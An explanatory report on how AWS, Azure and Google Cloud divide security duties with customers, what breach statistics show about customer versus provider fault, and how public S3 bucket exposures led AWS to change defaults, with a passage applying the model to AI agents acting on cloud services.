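# Cloud shared responsibility models as a precedent for dividing safety duties over AI agents

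## How AWS, Azure and Google Cloud divide security duties with their customers

A shared responsibility model is a cloud provider's published statement of which security duties it performs and which its customers must perform. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft (whose cloud platform is Azure) and Google Cloud each publish one. The statements address a persistent misunderstanding about how much the provider does. Simorjay's *Shared Responsibilities For Cloud Computing* (2016), a Microsoft white paper, complains that many organisations moving to the cloud wrongly expect the provider to take full responsibility for securing their data. The US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) still found customers overestimating the provider's share and leaving necessary work undone.

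A similar division of duties is now at issue for AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as calls to a service, to complete a task. When an agent deletes a company's database, it sends commands to a provider's service. The provider, the people who built the agent, and the company that gave it access could each have prevented the loss. Cloud providers and their customers have dealt with a two-party version of this problem for well over a decade.

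### What a customer rents

Cloud computing is on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of computing resources, such as servers, storage and applications. This is the usual definition, from Mell and Grance's *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Customers order what they need without dealing with a person at the provider, and typically pay for what they use.

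Mell and Grance distinguish three types of service by how much the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing power, storage and networks and runs any software it chooses on them, including its own operating system. The typical product is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. With platform as a service (PaaS), the customer brings an application it has written or bought, and the provider supplies the servers, storage and operating system to run it. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished application, such as web-based email, and controls a few settings at most.

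People can use these services through a web page, but much of the traffic comes from programs. A program, including an agent, sends commands to a service through an interface called an API. It proves that it has permission with a secret string called a token. The token scope is the set of actions and resources that the token permits, which can range from only reading the files in one folder to deleting everything in the account. Cloud platforms, as the NSA puts it, "do what they're told". The service checks the token and carries out the command, and no one at the provider reviews it first.

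Each service also has settings, and a default is the setting that applies when the customer chooses nothing. A misconfiguration is a setting within the customer's control that leaves a system less protected than the customer needs or believes it to be. It can do harm even when the service is working as configured.

### Three ways of drawing the line

Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" the cloud. AWS secures the buildings, the hardware, the networks and the software that runs the services, up to and including the virtualization layer, which divides a physical machine into virtual ones. The customer is responsible for what it puts in the cloud and how it sets things up, and the amount of work this takes depends on the product. On Amazon EC2, which rents out virtual machines, the customer updates the guest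 operating system (the one inside the virtual machine), maintains any software it installs, and configures a firewall that AWS supplies. On Amazon S3, a storage service, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, but the customer still manages and classifies its data, chooses among the encryption options and sets permissions.

AWS applies the same split to what auditors call controls, meaning individual safeguards, and in AWS's *Shared responsibility*, a chapter of its security guidance, it gives them labels:

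- Inherited controls are ones the customer receives complete from AWS, such as locks and fire protection at the data centre.
- Shared controls are ones that each side performs separately on its own layer. AWS patches flaws in the infrastructure while the customer patches its guest operating system and applications, and each side trains its own staff.
- Customer-specific controls depend on the application and belong to the customer alone, for example a rule that certain data must stay within a particular secured zone.

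Microsoft prefers a table. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility* has a chart of ten duties against the type of service, condensed here by grouping the rows that never change:

| Duty | IaaS | PaaS | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and data; devices; accounts and identities | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Identity and directory infrastructure | Customer | Shared | Shared |
| Applications | Customer | Shared | Microsoft |
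| Network controls | Customer | Shared | Microsoft |
| Operating system | Customer | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Physical hosts, physical network, physical data centre | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |

A Packt book on Azure sorts security duties into those that always belong to the customer, those that always belong to Microsoft, and those that vary with the type of service. Microsoft itself says that customers are always responsible for their data, endpoints (the phones and computers that people connect with), accounts and access management, whichever service they buy.

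The cells marked "shared" are the hardest to interpret. Simorjay explains them with multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Microsoft must make sure that MFA works, and the customer must decide whether and how to use it, so both have duties for the same safeguard. AWS uses "shared control" to mean something closer to two separate jobs of the same kind, one for AWS and one for the customer. A customer who sees "shared" in Microsoft's table therefore knows that it has something to do, but has to check the specific product's documentation to find out what.

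Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility shared fate* also divides duties in a matrix by type of service, but adds a fourth column for functions as a service, or serverless, in which small pieces of code run when an event occurs, such as a file upload. Google describes the division of duties there as similar to SaaS. In every column, Google is responsible for the underlying network and infrastructure, and the customer is responsible for its access policies and data. Google also points to duties that a matrix by service type leaves out. A business that handles card payments must meet the card industry's security standard, for which Google publishes a separate matrix. A business with customers in the European Union may have to keep their data there, and is responsible for making sure the data stays in Google's European regions.

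All three companies make the provider responsible for securing the data centers and the machines in them, and the customer responsible for deciding who gets access and what to store. They differ on the duties in between, and partly in how they classify them. AWS goes product by product, while Microsoft and Google go by type of service, which can mislead. Google lists its file storage service under infrastructure, the category in which it says the customer does most of the security work. AWS describes its equivalent, S3, as an "abstracted" service in which AWS runs everything up to the platform. A customer relying on these labels would expect far more work on Google's storage than on AWS's, yet neither product has an operating system for the customer to patch. In *Shared responsibility for reliability*, Microsoft calls the categories a useful broad grouping but tells customers to check their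 duties for each service.

### One shop, three services

Suppose a small online shop runs its website on an Amazon EC2 virtual machine, keeps its files in an S3 bucket (a container in Amazon's storage service), and uses Google Workspace for staff email. The shop, Amazon and Google divide the security duties as follows.

| | Virtual machine | Storage bucket | Hosted email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who patches | AWS patches the host and virtualization layer; the shop patches the guest operating system and the website software | AWS | Google |
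| Who sets access | The shop, through firewall rules and logins | The shop, through permissions | The shop, through staff accounts and login rules |
| Who backs up | The shop | The shop | The shop, for any copies it wants beyond Google's own safeguards |

Who has to patch a flaw depends on the type of service. If the flaw is in the virtual machine's operating system, the shop has to install the fix, and its website is exposed until it does. If the flaw is in the software behind the bucket or the mailboxes, the provider fixes it, and the shop need not know about it. Customers pay for more complete services in large part to reduce this work. Simorjay makes the same comparison for a website on Azure. On a virtual machine, the administrator has to secure both the machine and the web service, which takes expertise in several fields. On a managed platform, Microsoft handles patches, malware protection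 and basic configuration.

In every column, the shop is responsible for deciding who has access. Only the shop knows that a bookkeeper has left and should lose access to her mailbox, or that a contractor needs to reach the web server for one week in May.

The last row surprises people most, because cloud storage is very reliable. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model for Resiliency*, AWS keeps the infrastructure running, and the customer is responsible for backup, replication and versioning (keeping the earlier state of a file after somebody changes or deletes it), for both S3 and virtual machines. A file in a bucket still needs another copy because the provider's redundancy protects the shop against a failed disk but not against a valid command to delete the file, which the service will carry out.

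Microsoft takes much the same position on Azure. Many Azure services can make backups, some automatically, but Microsoft leaves the customer to verify that backups are on and to configure them. Microsoft's *Resiliency in the cloud empowered by shared responsibility and Azure Essentials* makes the company responsible for providing the means of backup and the customer responsible for developing and testing the recovery plan.

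The shop's email falls under Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, a contract that also covers Workspace. Google agrees to protect customer data against accidental destruction and to help restore access after an incident. The customer agrees to keep copies of its data "as appropriate". Under another clause, if the customer uses the service to delete data and cannot itself recover it, the deletion counts as an instruction to Google to delete the data from its systems too. Google must do so within 180 days unless the law requires it to keep the data. The clause has no exception for deletions the customer did not intend.

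When the shop moves from a virtual machine to hosted email, it no longer has to handle patching, but it is still responsible for access and backup. One wrong setting or command in either area can cause a serious loss.

### Shared fate

Google Cloud's own account of shared responsibility criticizes the model, saying it "stops short" of helping customers to better security. Google notes that products change constantly and each has its own options, and that most companies use several types of service at once and have to work out how the safeguards interact. It also says that neither side's duties are well defined when an incident occurs, because the customer often cannot investigate without the provider's help.

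Google's remedy is "shared fate", a term from a 2016 discussion of IT operations. Google Cloud's post *It's time for 'shared responsibility' to evolve. Here's why* argues that a hard boundary between provider and customer can leave both unsure who watches for threats, who recommends settings and who raises the alarm. In ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility*, Google's Nick Godfrey also describes the boundaries as too rigid and the resulting gaps as dangerous. Under shared fate, Google would give customers secure defaults and "blueprints", ready-made configurations in code that they can deploy unchanged. A policy that the customer sets at a high level would apply automatically to everything below it. Google also arranged for the insurers Munich Re and Allianz to offer cover to its cloud customers.

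Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud and former Gartner analyst, argues for the change in a short blog post, Security Boulevard's *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* He begins with Gartner's forecast that customers would be at fault in 99% of cloud security failures through 2025. Chuvakin accepts the figure as roughly right but sees it as a sign that security work is falling to the party less able to do it, since customers have less money, knowledge and staff for difficult security problems than cloud providers do.

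Chuvakin uses a puzzle to show that the customer's percentage of the blame is a poor target. A customer could lower its share by moving to an incompetent provider, which would cause more of the failures, but the customer would be worse off. Moving to an excellent provider would push the customer's share up towards 99.99%, even though the customer would be safer. So a provider can perform all its own duties properly, and improve every year, without reducing the failures that make up most of the total. To reduce those, it has to do something about the customer's duties.

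Later, Chuvakin (2023), in *Why Shared Fate is a Better Way to Manage Cloud Risk*, gave more specific reasons. Many customers lack the skills to handle their share of security, and insisting that it is their duty does not give them those skills. Resellers and firms that manage cloud systems for others often stand between provider and customer, and the classic model has no clear place for them. Customers are also often unsure who should adjust default settings, and new customers may not know what to change them to.

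The argument works as well with any large majority as with 99%. Its weaker step is from "better resourced" to "should do more", because resources help only with some tasks. Google's engineers can write a safer configuration than the shop's owner can, but they can't properly decide which of the shop's employees should read its invoices.

Providers can reply that they don't know what each customer means to expose. The shop's bucket may hold product photographs, which must be public for the website to work, next to invoices, which must not be. The storage service handles both simply as files. Simorjay says that customers are responsible for telling sensitive data from marketing material meant for the public. *Understanding the Shared Responsibility Model in Cloud Services Agreements* (2018), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds a commercial reason. It says providers are generally indifferent to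 the type of data they hold, because their pricing gives them no reason to protect one type better than another. Privacy is another reason. AWS promises in its customer agreement not to look at customers' content except to run the service or obey the law, and Google Cloud disclaims any duty to examine customer data for information that falls under special legal rules. Customers would probably not want a provider to read every file to judge whether it should be public, since that would compromise the confidentiality of their data.

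The customer must have the final choice over who can access a service, but the provider picks the setting it starts with. In 2016, according to Simorjay, a new web service on Azure was open to the public by default, which suits a shop's website but not an internal payroll tool. A provider that cannot tell which of the two it is hosting can still consider which mistake would do more harm. A shop whose photograph is private by mistake will notice the gap in its website and can fix it by changing one setting, but an invoice that is public by mistake may go unnoticed until a stranger has downloaded it. When the harms are this unequal, a provider that doesn't know what the customer intends has reason to keep access closed by default, although this adds a step for every customer who wants a file to be public.

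Shared fate mainly changes the customer's starting point, since a customer that does nothing would begin from a safer configuration. Google states in its post that customers remain "ultimately accountable" for their risks. Under the data processing addendum, customers are still responsible for securing their login credentials and keeping their own copies of their data, and they agree that Google's measures are adequate to the risk. Some of the help that Google lists under shared fate consists of products, including a premium tier of its security monitoring service.

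### Tasks and liability

A shared responsibility model divides tasks between the provider and the customer, so the customer can see which tasks will not get done unless they do them. Who pays when something goes wrong depends on the contract and the law, not on the model. Microsoft's 2016 white paper opens with a notice that it is for information only and carries no warranty.

AWS's customer agreement, in the version of June 2026, broadly follows the shared responsibility model in dividing security duties, but it can leave the customer with most of the loss when AWS fails in its share. AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, and customers are responsible for configuring the services properly and for backing up. However, AWS provides the services "as is". Neither side owes the other anything for lost profits, and AWS does not owe the customer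 the value of lost content. With a few exceptions, such as third-party claims that one side has agreed to cover, total liability cannot exceed what the customer paid for the service concerned over the preceding 12 months. For a shop that pays $100 a month for storage, the limit is $1,200, even if the failure was clearly in AWS's share of the duties.

Outsiders harmed by a breach, such as the shop's own customers, are not parties to this contract. The shop keeps its legal obligations to them, as Law Journal Newsletters' *Under Shared Responsibility Cloud Model, Data Owners Retain Control of Access* (2022) reminds businesses that store data with a cloud provider. Baker McKenzie's *Vendor has and should accept unlimited liability for data security breaches* (2016), which argues against the claim in its title, points out that data protection laws do not prescribe how customer and provider divide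 commercial liability between them. Unlike a small shop that clicks "I Accept", sophisticated companies negotiate this division, often according to which side contributed most to the breach and whether the provider kept to its contract and its own security policies.

Contracts can also be vaguer than the models. Morgan Lewis found that contracts often lack details about who does what, who must notify whom, and which security standards apply. A precise contract, however, may narrow the provider's duties. Google promises to notify customers promptly of a "data incident", which it defines as a breach of Google's own security. That definition does not seem to cover strangers reading the shop's files because the shop set the permissions wrongly, so the clause would not require Google to tell the shop.

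### The parties around an AI agent

Now let the shop put an AI agent to work on its bucket, with the task of clearing out photographs of discontinued products. The shop gives the agent a token. The agent lists the files, decides which ones are obsolete, and sends delete commands to the storage service's API. If it deletes the invoices as well, the loss involves more parties than a cloud contract usually names:

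- The called service is the service whose API the agent uses, here the storage service. Its operator decides what a delete command does, how narrow a token scope can be, and whether a deletion takes effect at once.
- The agent developer builds the software around the model and decides which tools and checks the agent has, for instance whether it must ask a person before deleting anything.
- The model provider trains and supplies the model that the agent runs on.
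- The deploying organisation puts the agent to work on its own systems and gives it access. In the example this is the shop.

One company can fill several of these roles. For example, a cloud provider may sell an agent that uses the provider's own model and operates the provider's own services.

Under the existing cloud terms, it is fairly clear that the shop bears the loss. AWS holds customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, except to the extent that AWS's breach of the agreement caused it. An agent with the shop's token acts under the shop's account, so the shop is responsible for its mistakes. Microsoft likewise holds customers accountable for how they apply AI in their own environment. But the shop did not write the agent or train the model, and it had no say in how the delete command works. Like the customer in Chuvakin's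 argument, it carries the duty but has the least means of performing it. In the shop's case, two further companies stand between it and the cloud provider, and both have more control over the agent's behaviour than the shop does.

The shop must still decide what the agent may access, since nobody else knows which files matter. It is an open question whether the services that agents call or the agents' developers should be responsible for each of the remaining safeguards, such as access tokens with narrow permissions, confirmation before a destructive command and a way to recover deleted data.

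## How often cloud breaches fell in the customer's share

The best-known estimate of how often customers are at fault is 99%, a figure Chuvakin accepted as roughly right. It is a forecast by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, and the third of its kind that Gartner published between 2015 and 2019. Counts of actual incidents are rarer. In most of the cases they cover, the failure was in a duty that belonged to the customer, but the reported causes differ widely from one count to another.

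### Gartner's three forecasts

In its strategic predictions for 2016 and beyond, Gartner forecast that 95% of cloud security failures by 2020 would be the customer's fault. TechRadar's *The public cloud is not safe* quotes Gartner's reason, that only "a small percentage" of security incidents at companies using the cloud had come from vulnerabilities that were the provider's fault. This claim about past incidents may well have been true, but it contains no number, so a reader cannot tell why Gartner forecast 95% rather than 85%. TechRadar's headline, that the public cloud is unsafe "and it's your fault", omits the forecast's date and uncertainty.

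Gartner (2018) moved the date to 2022 and gave the figure as "at least 95 percent". The prediction appeared in a press release about a survey that asked 110 senior executives which risks worried them. A hurried reader could mistake it for a survey finding, but the survey did not count breaches.

The 99% figure appeared a year later in *Is the Cloud Secure?* (Panetta, 2019), a Gartner article that listed it under the heading "Act on cloud predictions", with 2025 as the end date. Going from 95% to 99% cuts the provider's share of failures fivefold, from one in 20 to one in 100. Panetta gives no data for either the figure or the increase. The article's purpose was to persuade chief information officers that exaggerated fears about providers were holding their companies back, and that they should look at their own use of the cloud instead. That advice would be sound even if the true figure were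 80%.

The forecast has changed further as others have repeated it. In the conference talk *Learning from AWS Customer Security Incidents*, McCarthy (2022) credits Gartner with predicting that more than 99% of cloud breaches will stem from "preventable misconfigurations or mistakes by end users". This is narrower than "the customer's fault", which would also cover a failure to patch. The security firm Kratikal moves the date to 2026 and names misconfiguration as the driving factor. Gartner's own deadline has passed, but checking the forecast would require a full count of cloud security failures, and no public one exists.

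### Counts of incidents

The nearest thing to one for AWS is a list kept by the security engineer Rami McCarthy, which appears under a username as ramimac's *Catalog of AWS Customer Security Incidents* (2021). McCarthy set out to index every publicly disclosed incident with a known root cause. The main table names 61, from May 2014 to June 2025. Sorted by the cause McCarthy gives, they break down as follows:

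- 31 began with leaked or stolen credentials. DXC Technologies, for example, exposed a private AWS key on the code-sharing site GitHub, and somebody used it to start 244 virtual machines for mining cryptocurrency.
- 9 began with a misconfigured or exposed service.
- 6 involved former employees or contractors. One former Cisco engineer still had access five months after resigning and deleted about 450 virtual machines.
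- 5 began with vulnerable software.
- 4 began with tampered or compromised software or machines, mostly from an outside supplier.
- 6 have no known cause, despite the aim of the list.

None of the 55 known causes was a failure of AWS's own infrastructure. The closest was a machine image with hidden mining software, offered among AWS's community images.

Sorting the breaches involves some judgement. Tesla left an administration console open to the internet, which looks like a misconfiguration, but McCarthy's 2022 talk lists that case under "application vulnerability", along with incidents at Imperva, JW Player and Capital One. Counting those four as software flaws would change the totals from nine misconfigurations and five software flaws to five misconfigurations and nine software flaws.

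McCarthy's largest exclusion, which matters more, is exposed data stores, such as storage buckets that anyone can read and databases open to the internet. The catalogue omits them because other lists already cover them. In ramimac.me's *BSidesCT 2020* (2020), the summary of an earlier talk, McCarthy complained that coverage of cloud breaches concentrated on the simplest ones, especially open S3 buckets. The exclusion makes sense for a list meant to help companies decide what to spend money on, but it removes a very common kind of misconfiguration.

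Datadog Security Labs, part of the monitoring company Datadog, reviewed the breaches of 2022 and found close to 20 publicly reported ones through public S3 buckets. McCarthy's main table lists seven incidents of all kinds for that year. Credentials dominate the catalogue partly because McCarthy left out breaches through public buckets.

Datadog names three other main weaknesses for 2022: leaked long-lived credentials, search databases open to the internet without a password, and a web application flaw that lets an attacker steal the application's cloud credentials. It gives no total for the year or share for each cause. It also draws on McCarthy's catalogue, so the two sources are not independent.

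Both rely on what became public, and some causes become public more easily than others. Anyone can scan for an open storage bucket, and researchers do so professionally, but usually only the victim and the thief can know about a stolen key. Public reports therefore probably overstate how often exposed storage is the cause.

### Figures from investigators

Companies that investigate breaches see cases that never reach the press. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) has two sets of figures for the second half of 2025. One covers how attackers got into customers' systems on Google Cloud. The other covers cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, on all the major clouds and on hosted software. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) is much larger, with data from almost a hundred contributors on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches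 in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. However, it covers breaches of every kind, including those outside the cloud.

| Sample | Credentials | Misconfiguration | Vulnerable software |
|---|---|---|---|
| ramimac: 61 AWS incidents, exposed data stores left out | 51% | 15% | 8% |
| Google Cloud: attacks on its customers | 27.2% | 21%, plus 4.9% for exposed interfaces | 44.5% |
| Google Cloud: Mandiant's cases | 21% stolen credentials; 83% for all identity-related routes | 7% | 2% |
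| Verizon: all breaches | 13% as the first step | Under 9% for errors of all kinds | 31% as the first step |

The columns are only roughly comparable. Verizon's figures for how breaches began leave out those caused by error or by insiders misusing their access. Its figure for errors also includes lost devices and letters sent to the wrong address. Verizon counts 13% of breaches as starting with credential abuse, but finds it at some stage in 39%. Mandiant's 83% includes cases where attackers tricked employees by phone or email, or stole tokens from other companies' software.

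In the same six months, vulnerable software accounted for 44.5% of one Google sample and 2% of the other, so a company choosing what to fix first would set opposite priorities depending on which sample it used. Mandiant's sample comes from organisations that call in investigators, often after a large theft of data, while the Google Cloud sample includes many automated attacks by people who want free computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

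The Google Cloud sample also changed abruptly. The previous edition of Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* attributed 47.1% of incidents in the first half of 2025 to weak or absent credentials, 29.4% to misconfiguration and only 2.9% to software flaws. Google suggests that its secure defaults and better protection of credentials may have closed the easier routes, driving attackers towards software flaws.

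The figures are weak evidence for that. Google warns that they reflect a subset of activity and may not represent all customers, and it does not say how many incidents they are based on. If each incident counts once, the published percentages require at least 34 incidents in the first half of the year and 81 in the second. With samples of that size, software flaws would have risen from one case to 36, and misconfigurations from 10 to 17, even though misconfigurations fell as a share of the total. The real samples may be larger, but at any size a category's share can fall while its count rises if other categories grow faster.

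Chuvakin is also cautious in Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026), where he notes that "a dozen more mundane answers" may explain the jump, though some readers will credit it to AI finding more flaws. One candidate is React2Shell, a single flaw in a popular web framework that attackers were using to install mining software within about 48 hours of its disclosure in late 2025.

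### Opinion surveys and overlapping categories

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a ranking of top threats that often appears alongside these figures. Misconfiguration ranked first in 2024 but fell to fifth in 2026, behind identity and access management, attacks that use AI, third-party resources, and insecure interfaces. The Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Emerges as an Attack Enabler and Target* (2026) reports that concerns about providers and their infrastructure rated too low to make the list.

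The Cloud Security Alliance based its ranking on the opinions of 507 security professionals, who scored 23 issues from 1 to 10 for importance (Campus Technology, *CSA's Top Cloud Threats*, 2026). The average scores for first and fifth place were 7.95 and 7.77, a gap of only 0.18 points, so a company could reasonably ignore the order. Yet *2026 Cloud Security Index* (Andrew, 2026), written for the security firm Intruder, relies partly on this ranking to support the statement that misconfiguration is "consistently where cloud breaches start", even though the ranking contains no count of breaches.

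The categories also overlap. The Alliance puts excessive permissions and exposed credentials under both identity management and misconfiguration. It also lists misconfiguration and weak credentials as common causes of system vulnerabilities, which have their own entry. The overlap does little harm in a list of concerns, but it makes a claim such as "most breaches come from misconfiguration" almost impossible to check, because a broad enough definition of misconfiguration covers nearly every mistake a customer can make.

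The cause of a breach matters for dividing duties because different causes need different remedies. To prevent customers from leaving buckets open to the public by mistake, the provider can make new buckets private by default. Private buckets don't stop a thief who has a valid password, because the thief can log in as an authorised user, but the provider can require MFA or make keys expire. If the customer runs an outdated program on a rented virtual machine, none of these measures fixes the flaw, and somebody has to install the update.

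### From the customer's share to the customer's fault

All three problems usually fall in the customer's share, but their combined total does not by itself show that customers were at fault, because the provider had already decided which duties were theirs. All three models leave access to the customer, so an analyst will assign a breach through a stolen password to the customer. A high percentage therefore reflects where the provider drew the line, and attackers' preference for logins over data centres, as much as how well either side did its work.

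Whether a breach counts as the customer's failure depends on how the service divides duties between customer and provider. An unpatched operating system flaw is the customer's failure on a rented virtual machine but the provider's on a managed platform, even if it stays open for the same length of time.

Some data sources exclude provider failures by design. AWS's Customer Incident Response Team helps during security events "on the customer side" of its model, so statistics from its cases would put every failure in the customer's share, however well AWS had performed its own duties. Google's breakdown similarly has no category for a failure by Google. Credentials, misconfiguration, exposed interfaces and third-party software account for all but 2.5% of its sample. Google states that its core infrastructure was not breached in the software attacks, and the figures are consistent with this,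 but they were not collected to test it.

Provider failures may also be undercounted. McCarthy told Datadog Security Labs that cloud providers are the most likely source of better data, since they have "incentives to highlight risks on the customer side" of the model. They have less reason to publicise their own failures, and outsiders may have no way to find them. The known cases are therefore a minimum, but the hidden number is not necessarily large, because a serious failure at a provider can affect many customers at once and is then hard to conceal. The theft of a Microsoft signing key and the deletion of the pension fund UniSuper's cloud both became public.

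Customers also keep quiet about breaches, and McCarthy does not expect many to volunteer details, given the cost and the risk. Even when a breach is disclosed, its cause is not always clear. When the Indian broker Upstox suffered a breach in 2021, a researcher blamed a compromised access key, while the chief executive blamed third-party data-warehouse systems, according to blog.christophetd.fr. Anyone counting breaches by cause has to choose one account or record the cause as "unknown".

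Even with a complete list, counting incidents would treat large and small breaches alike. McCarthy's catalogue gives one row to the theft of $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit and one row to Nature's Basket, where a researcher found and reported exposed keys and no damage was recorded. Counting incidents also tends to understate provider failures, because a failure that hit a thousand customers could be a single row, while a thousand careless customers would each get their own.

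### When many customers make the same mistake

If hundreds of shops in a thousand leave their invoices open to the public, the service they use needs examining, whereas if only one does, the shop is the likely cause. Datadog makes this point about the databases Elasticsearch, Redis and MongoDB. They did not require a login by default, so Datadog was not surprised that customers also set them up insecurely in the cloud.

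Andrew reports that the most common issues on AWS "barely overlap" with those on Google Cloud, and that Azure's differ from both. This suggests that the design of the services contributes to customers' mistakes, since carelessness alone would presumably lead to much the same mistakes on every cloud. But the finding doesn't measure the effect of design, and the differences could also exist because different kinds of company choose different clouds, or because a scanning firm may look for different faults on each.

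Even cloud companies sometimes fail at the duties they assign to their customers. Datadog's review of 2022 includes credentials that Microsoft employees exposed on GitHub, Microsoft data in a publicly accessible Azure store, and an open database belonging to a division of Amazon. Houston Hopkins, a security engineer whom Datadog interviewed, concluded that "no one is immune". A business with no security staff is unlikely to avoid these mistakes just by reading the documentation more carefully.

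Organisations may fail to patch because they lack the capacity. Verizon looked at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with vulnerabilities that the US government lists as known to be exploited. They had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier, while the number facing the typical organisation had risen by almost half. Between 60% and 70% were still open a week after detection, and that share hardly changed over three years despite new tools and processes. These organisations had a duty to patch and mostly knew about the flaws, but Verizon's explanation is that they had more than they could handle.

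### Ten invented breaches, counted twice

The ten breaches below illustrate the difference between holding a duty and being the only one able to prevent a loss. They are invented, so the totals illustrate the method and are not an estimate.

| Breach | Who held the duty | Default that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A shop's invoices sit in a public bucket | Customer | New buckets are private |
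| 2. A clinic's scans sit in a public bucket | Customer | New buckets are private |
| 3. A school's database accepts anyone without a password | Customer | The database requires a login |
| 4. A thief logs in with a bookkeeper's stolen password | Customer | Login requires MFA |
| 5. A thief logs in with an administrator's stolen password | Customer | Login requires MFA |
| 6. A thief finds a two-year-old access key in published code | Customer | Keys expire after 90 days |
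| 7. A former employee logs in to an account nobody closed | Customer | None |
| 8. A manager shares a folder with the wrong client | Customer | None |
| 9. An attacker exploits an old program on a virtual machine | Customer | None |
| 10. An attacker exploits a flaw in the provider's login system | Provider | None; the provider had to fix the flaw |

The first count has nine breaches in the customer's share and one in the provider's, so a headline writer could say customers were at fault 90% of the time. If the provider never disclosed its breach, the figure would be nine out of nine, or 100%.

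By the second count, a default would have stopped six of the ten breaches. The provider could also have prevented the one caused by its own flaw, which brings the total to seven. Breaches 7 to 9 depended on the customer's own staff, clients and software, so only the customer could have prevented them. Both counts are correct. Customers can use the first to see which duties they have to perform, and providers can use the second to see where changing their service would help.

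The second count depends on which defaults are considered, since a service that refused every request would prevent every breach. A default therefore belongs in the third column only if most customers could work with it and would leave it on. Breach 6 is doubtful because a key that expires after 90 days can bring down a shop's website, and the administrator may then turn the expiry off. Without breach 6, the defaults would have stopped five breaches. Analysts cannot settle such cases from incident reports, which describe what went wrong under the settings of the time. They need to see what happened after a provider changed a default.

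### How firm the figures are

It is fairly certain that most publicly known cloud breaches with a known cause fell in the customer's share. McCarthy's catalogue, Datadog's review and Google's figures all support this, and even a good number of hidden provider failures would probably not reverse a majority this large. No published count is precise enough to show whether the majority is 90% or 99%, and Gartner's number should carry no more weight than an experienced analyst's opinion.

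The evidence on causes is weaker. In two recent samples from investigators, misconfiguration in the narrow sense accounts for 7% and 21% of cases. Stolen or weak credentials are more common than misconfiguration in both samples and in McCarthy's catalogue, though the comparison in the catalogue would look different if it included the exposed buckets. The share of cases attributed to vulnerable software varies too much between samples to give a general figure.

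None of these sources measures how many breaches in the customer's share a different default would have prevented. The most direct evidence comes from individual services, beginning with the storage buckets that customers kept leaving open.

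## Public storage buckets and the change of default

Two of the ten invented breaches involved a public bucket, and both counted as preventable by a default of "new buckets are private". Real S3 buckets have had that default since AWS opened the service in 2006, but customers still exposed them by changing the permissions later. AWS eventually changed a different default, so that new buckets block changes that would make them public.

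### How a private bucket became public

A bucket holds files, which AWS calls objects, and customers could open these files to outsiders in three places. The bucket has an access control list, which names who may read or write, and each object has its own. The bucket can also have a policy, a document of rules that can grant access to other accounts or to everyone. AWS's November 2017 post *New Amazon S3 Encryption & Security Features* presents the combination as giving customers very fine control, but a public grant in any one of the three places could let strangers in.

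The online shop's invoices could be public even if the bucket's access list showed only the shop's own account. A web designer might have added a policy that let anyone read every file in the bucket, so that the product photographs would load on the website. Or the program that uploaded the photographs might have marked each file as publicly readable, and somebody later used the same program for the invoices. To be certain the invoices were private, the owner had to check the access list, the bucket's policy and the settings on each file, and work out how they combined.

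AWS's terminology could also mislead. In July 2017 the security firm UpGuard revealed that Dow Jones had exposed the details of at least 2.2 million customers through a bucket open to "authenticated users". iTnews' *AWS warns users about open S3 buckets* explains that the term meant anyone with an AWS account, which is free to obtain. An administrator could easily take it to mean the company's own staff.

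### The Deep Root Analytics exposure

The largest known exposure of voter data at the time came from Deep Root Analytics, a firm that advises US political campaigns on television advertising and had a contract with the Republican National Committee. On 12 June 2017 Chris Vickery, an analyst at UpGuard, found a Deep Root bucket that anyone could read without a password. According to UpGuard's *The RNC Files* (2017), it held personal details of more than 198 million American voters, including birth dates, home addresses, phone numbers and party affiliation. SecurityWeek reported that federal authorities learned of the exposure on 14 June and that Deep Root secured the data the same day.

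Vickery told Dark Reading (*RNC Voter Data on 198 Million Americans Exposed in the Cloud*) that Deep Root had set the files to public rather than private, and that outsiders could download most of them. In a statement to The Intercept (2017), Deep Root took full responsibility and blamed a change in the access settings, made after its last security review on 1 June. The company said it did not yet know how the change had happened, did not believe its systems had been hacked, and knew of nobody except Vickery who had accessed the data. If Deep Root had the date right, the bucket was open for less than two weeks.

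AWS had made buckets private by default and supplied tools for changing that setting, with published guidance on using them. It had not yet added a label for public buckets to its web console, or a control that blocked public access regardless of individual permissions. Under the shared responsibility model, the failure was clearly Deep Root's responsibility as the customer. But Deep Root had reviewed its settings on 1 June, so it had not simply ignored its duty. A single later change undid the settings it had reviewed, and S3 applied that change like any other.

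### From warnings to a block

In July 2017, after the Dow Jones case, AWS emailed customers whose buckets were open to the internet. CRN's *AWS Warns Users To Secure Storage Buckets* reports that AWS did not disclose how many customers it wrote to. The email, which AWSInsider (2017) reprinted from a Reddit post, listed the customer's buckets whose access lists let any internet user read them. AWS acknowledged in the email that some buckets, such as those behind public websites, are open for good reason. It could evidently detect which buckets were public, but it had to ask customers which were public by mistake. The email covered only access lists, so AWS may not have warned customers who had opened a bucket through a policy.

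In November 2017 AWS added an orange "Public" label to the console, with a note of whether an access list, a policy or both had made the bucket public. Anyone who looked at the console no longer had to check three places, but a company that managed its buckets through scripts had less reason to look. TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* concludes that none of the 2017 measures seemed to work. The article offers this as an impression, without a count, but exposures did continue. In August 2018 a researcher found that Spyfone, a company selling surveillance software to parents, had left a bucket open with several terabytes of photographs and other data from the people its customers were monitoring, according to Fortune (2018).

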